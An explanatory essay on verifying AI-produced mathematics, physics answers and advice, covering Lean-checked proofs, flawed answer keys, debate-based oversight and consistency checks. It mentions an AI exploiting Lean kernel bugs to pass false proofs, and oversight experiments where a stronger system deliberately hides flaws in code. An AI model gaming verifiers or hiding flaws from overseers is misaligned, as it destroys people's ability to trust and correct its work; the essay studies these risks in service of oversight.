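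Checking an answer isn't always easy. A driver can add up the length of a delivery route in a minute, but confirming that no route is shorter may take almost as much work as finding the shortest one. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have answers that can be checked quickly but that no method can find quickly. This conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, had been neither proved nor disproved as of late November 2026.

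### The Unique Games proof

The Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns puzzles like this one. Every town on a map needs a colour. Each road has a rule that pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other, such as "if this town is red, that one must be blue". If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find, because choosing a colour for one town settles the colours of every town connected to it. The puzzle gets harder when a few rules have to be broken.

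The conjecture states that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some colouring obeys 99 percent of the rules from puzzles where no colouring obeys more than 1 percent. NP-hard means at least as hard as any problem whose answers are quick to check. The conjecture also covers percentages even closer to 100 and 0.

Many results depend on the Unique Games Conjecture. For example, suppose you want to split a set of towns into two groups so that as many roads as possible run between the groups. An algorithm from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8 percent of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

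OpenAI published a proof on 6 October 2026. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. The argument relies on a code, a way of writing information so that simple tests reveal errors. In the proof, she saw neither of the codes that researchers normally use, and she called the new one "some alien craziness". She found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one component guaranteed, it had to combine claims from all over the paper to answer.

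Few people were better qualified to judge the proof than she was, but she couldn't follow it on the first evening. Even so, she and Aaronson could already be fairly sure the theorem was true, because OpenAI had also released a version in Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean's kernel, a small program, does this checking. As with multiplying the factors, the check doesn't depend on who found the answer or how.

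Lean checks only the formal proof, not any written explanation that comes with it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which showed that the Lean proof of another OpenAI result, about the equations of fluid flow, did not correspond to the written one. A mathematician who studied the written proof to learn why the theorem holds might therefore be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

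### How people checked the Riemann proof

Eight days before Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported the answers.

| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
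| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does it prove that exact statement? | Two independent programs compared the statements and found them identical |
| Does it exploit a bug in Lean? | Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof |

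Only the first question needed mathematical judgment, and it concerned a short statement rather than 17 million lines of code. People had also written that statement before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project it came from.

The last question matters because Lean's kernel has had bugs. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that some of them allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit the remaining weaknesses. Two of the checkers address this worry because they come with a formal proof that they can't accept false proofs. Aaronson also notes that people have had to retract several AI results that lacked Lean certificates, but so far none that had them.

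Proofs written for people are harder to check. On the day Alpöge released his code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems within about eight hours. So people now depend on AI to check some human work too.

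### Correct but not understood

Mathematicians still had very little idea why the Riemann proof worked. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge himself had not mastered large parts of the proof, and that a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three AI-assisted proofs by how well people have "digested" them and puts this one last. By 22 November the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had used several AI models to write a 265-page guide. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) explains that the guide reduces the problem to thirteen simpler statements but proves none of them outright.

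Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain" well enough to regenerate it yourself. Nobody could do that with the Riemann proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, so the AI's work doesn't qualify. They are right that mathematicians want explanations as well as verdicts. But their argument is about what should be called a "proof" and gives no reason to doubt the hypothesis.

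Understanding a piece of work matters more for judging its author than for judging the work itself. Readers who can follow an argument can see which steps were routine and which took ingenuity, but other readers know only that it succeeded.

### From the work to its author

A correct proof sets a minimum on the ability of whoever produced it, but that minimum depends on how much help they had. Torres notes that Alpöge, a number theorist, guided Claude for months, while OpenAI got most of its October results from a single prompt each. The Riemann hypothesis is the more famous problem, but its proof may be weaker evidence of what an AI system can do alone.

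The number of failures matters as well. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten major open problems. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that attempts at other problems had failed. A system with a 50 percent chance of solving each problem would solve about ten out of 20, and a system with a 5 percent chance would solve about ten out of 200. A list of ten solved problems doesn't distinguish between these systems unless readers also know how many problems were attempted.

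People also judge an author by how hard the task seemed. One of the ten results was about quantum parallel repetition, which the computer scientist Henry Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) writes that the result affected him personally in a way earlier announcements had not. He knows better than almost anyone how hard such problems are for people, but they may be easy for a different kind of mind.

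Matrix multiplication raises the same difficulty. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with *n* rows takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> steps by the ordinary method, and in November OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent is 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected proving any exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Either OpenAI's AI is far more capable than he thought, or the problem was easier. If mathematicians eventually reduce the proof to a few pages, the second explanation will look more likely.

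A strange or very long argument can also make its author seem more brilliant than it is. The shortened Riemann proof appeared within five days and has less than half a percent of the original's lines, so anyone impressed by the original's length was mostly impressed by lines the proof didn't need. Moshkovitz still suspects that a more natural code would work for Unique Games. The AI's May 2026 disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős was much easier for people to read. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls it innovative and reports that mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. Although the AI had the idea first, their quick improvement is fairly good evidence that people could have found it.

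Experts can be excellent judges of whether work is correct and still misjudge what its author can do. In July 2026 Buzzard said AI couldn't yet create a delicate 150-page proof, because language models fill gaps with plausible nonsense. The proof assistant Lean rejects such nonsense, and by November an AI system and a mathematician had produced a far longer proof.

### When the answer key is wrong

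Many AI tests avoid these difficulties by comparing answers with a key written by people, which works only if the key is right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring areas much longer. One problem was to find the Page time of a certain kind of black hole. The solver had to find a paper on a similar case in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four, and solve them numerically. This took one of that paper's authors about a day.

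GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right, at under $3 each. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected one in every such case. The problem it failed required the solver to work out which equation had produced a given curve. No other system solved it either, and the person who wrote the question had information that the solver lacked.

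Some arithmetic shows how the meaning of a disagreement changes as systems improve. Suppose 6 percent of the answers in a key are wrong, and the system's errors are independent of the key's. If the system is wrong 40 percent of the time, then when it disagrees with the key, the chance that the key is wrong and the system right is

(0.06 × 0.60) / (0.06 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.40) ≈ 8 percent.

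The last term covers cases where both are wrong in different ways. If the system is wrong only 2 percent of the time, the same calculation gives 75 percent. A grader who marks every disagreement as the system's mistake will usually be right about the first system and wrong about the second.

If nobody rechecks the key, a perfect system scores 94 percent on this test, and a system that had learned to make the same mistakes as people could score higher. Rechecking only the problems where the system and the expert disagree misses any error they share. Long numerical answers rarely match by accident, but a misconception common in the literature could lead both to the same wrong number.

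The physicists could correct their answer key because each problem had a definite answer and they could work through it again. They could still judge the answers, but they needed a disagreement to know which ones to recheck.

### Work with no quick check

Chandra and colleagues note that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory and a question worth asking about it. In their experience, agents asked to suggest new problems dwell on details that a person might find uninteresting. They say they can't quantify this and that other researchers may have had different experiences. The details may be unimportant, or physicists may not yet see why they matter, and it could take decades of research to find out which.

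Strategy and government policy are harder still to judge. If an AI system recommends a pension reform, the results may take thirty years to appear, and the country can't also run the old system to compare them. A good decision can also turn out badly by chance. If an adviser is right 60 percent of the time, you would need the outcomes of about 150 independent decisions to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing the adviser's record from coin flips, at the usual 5 percent standard of evidence. A ministry that made five such decisions a year would need thirty years to make that many, and the AI system would have changed many times by then.

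People can still check parts of an AI system's advice, such as its arithmetic, factual claims and predictions for the next few months. But they also have to judge whether the advice weighs those parts sensibly, and how convincing it sounds may influence that judgment. Persuasiveness is a poor guide, since AI systems already change people's minds more than professional persuaders do.

Researchers have tried to help weaker judges by having strong systems argue with each other. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, judges answered questions about a story they had not read, while two copies of a stronger language model defended different answers and quoted from the text. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without any help. But these judges lacked only the story and could understand a passage once they saw it, whereas Moshkovitz had the whole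 Unique Games paper and still couldn't follow it.

Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how differences in ability affect oversight, using language models of varying strength as both the overseers and the systems being overseen. They gave both sides Elo-like ratings. They estimated that oversight of a system rated 400 points higher than the overseer would succeed about 52 percent of the time in a debate, but only about 10 percent of the time when the overseer had to find a flaw that the system had deliberately hidden in computer code. A weaker judge's chances therefore depend heavily on the task. Judging strategic advice could resemble either task, and the judge might never learn whether the verdict was right.

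### Looking for contradictions

Someone who doesn't know the right answer can still notice when two answers can't both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. For example, a team must get through the group stage to win the World Cup. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning but only a 40 percent chance of getting through the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

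In general, the tester finds a relation *P* between questions that guarantees a relation *Q* between their true answers. A system *f* is consistent if, for all questions *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on,

*P*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, …) implies *Q*(*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>), *f*(*x*<sub>2</sub>), …).

A single inconsistency between a system's evaluations proves that it has made a mistake. Fluri and colleagues looked for such inconsistencies in Leela, the chess engine that later beat grandmasters at knight odds. If a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating it doesn't change who is winning, as any beginner can confirm. But on about 0.6 percent of 200,000 such positions, rotation changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. In one position from a master game, the engine gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning, but 0 percent after the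 move it recommended.

They also tested two OpenAI language models on questions about the future. The table shows how often each model's answers contradicted each other badly, by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 53% | 11% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 31% | 13% |
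| Some quantities can only rise or only fall, such as the 100-metre record | 42% | 16% |
| Probabilities for two related events obey Bayes' rule | 69% | 59% |

Fixing one kind of contradiction didn't fix the others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its failure rate on the first rule fell to 3 percent, but rose to 17 percent on rewording and 69 percent on Bayes' rule. If developers train a system to pass the known checks, its success on them may therefore be weak evidence that it is consistent elsewhere.

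Paleka, Tramèr and others later measured a forecaster's inconsistency by how much money a bettor could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60 percent chance of happening and a 55 percent chance of not happening. You could sell it a ticket on each outcome, for 60 cents and 55 cents, and pay a dollar on the winning one. You collect $1.15, pay out $1 and keep 15 cents whatever happens. They found that language models that were harder to exploit also tended to forecast more accurately, so the checks are useful before anyone knows the outcomes.

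Consistency is still a poor measure of capability. Leela gives inconsistent evaluations of positions that a beginner could compare, yet it would beat that beginner every time. A program that answers "50 percent" to every yes-or-no question obeys the rules about opposites, rewording and Bayes' theorem, but its answers give no information about the future.

To check an AI system's strategic advice, a minister could describe the same pension reform in several ways, or ask separately about its costs, effects and alternatives, and see whether the answers fit together. If they don't, the minister has found an error without needing to be an economist. But consistent answers can still be wrong if the system reasoned correctly from a false assumption about how people will behave when they retire.
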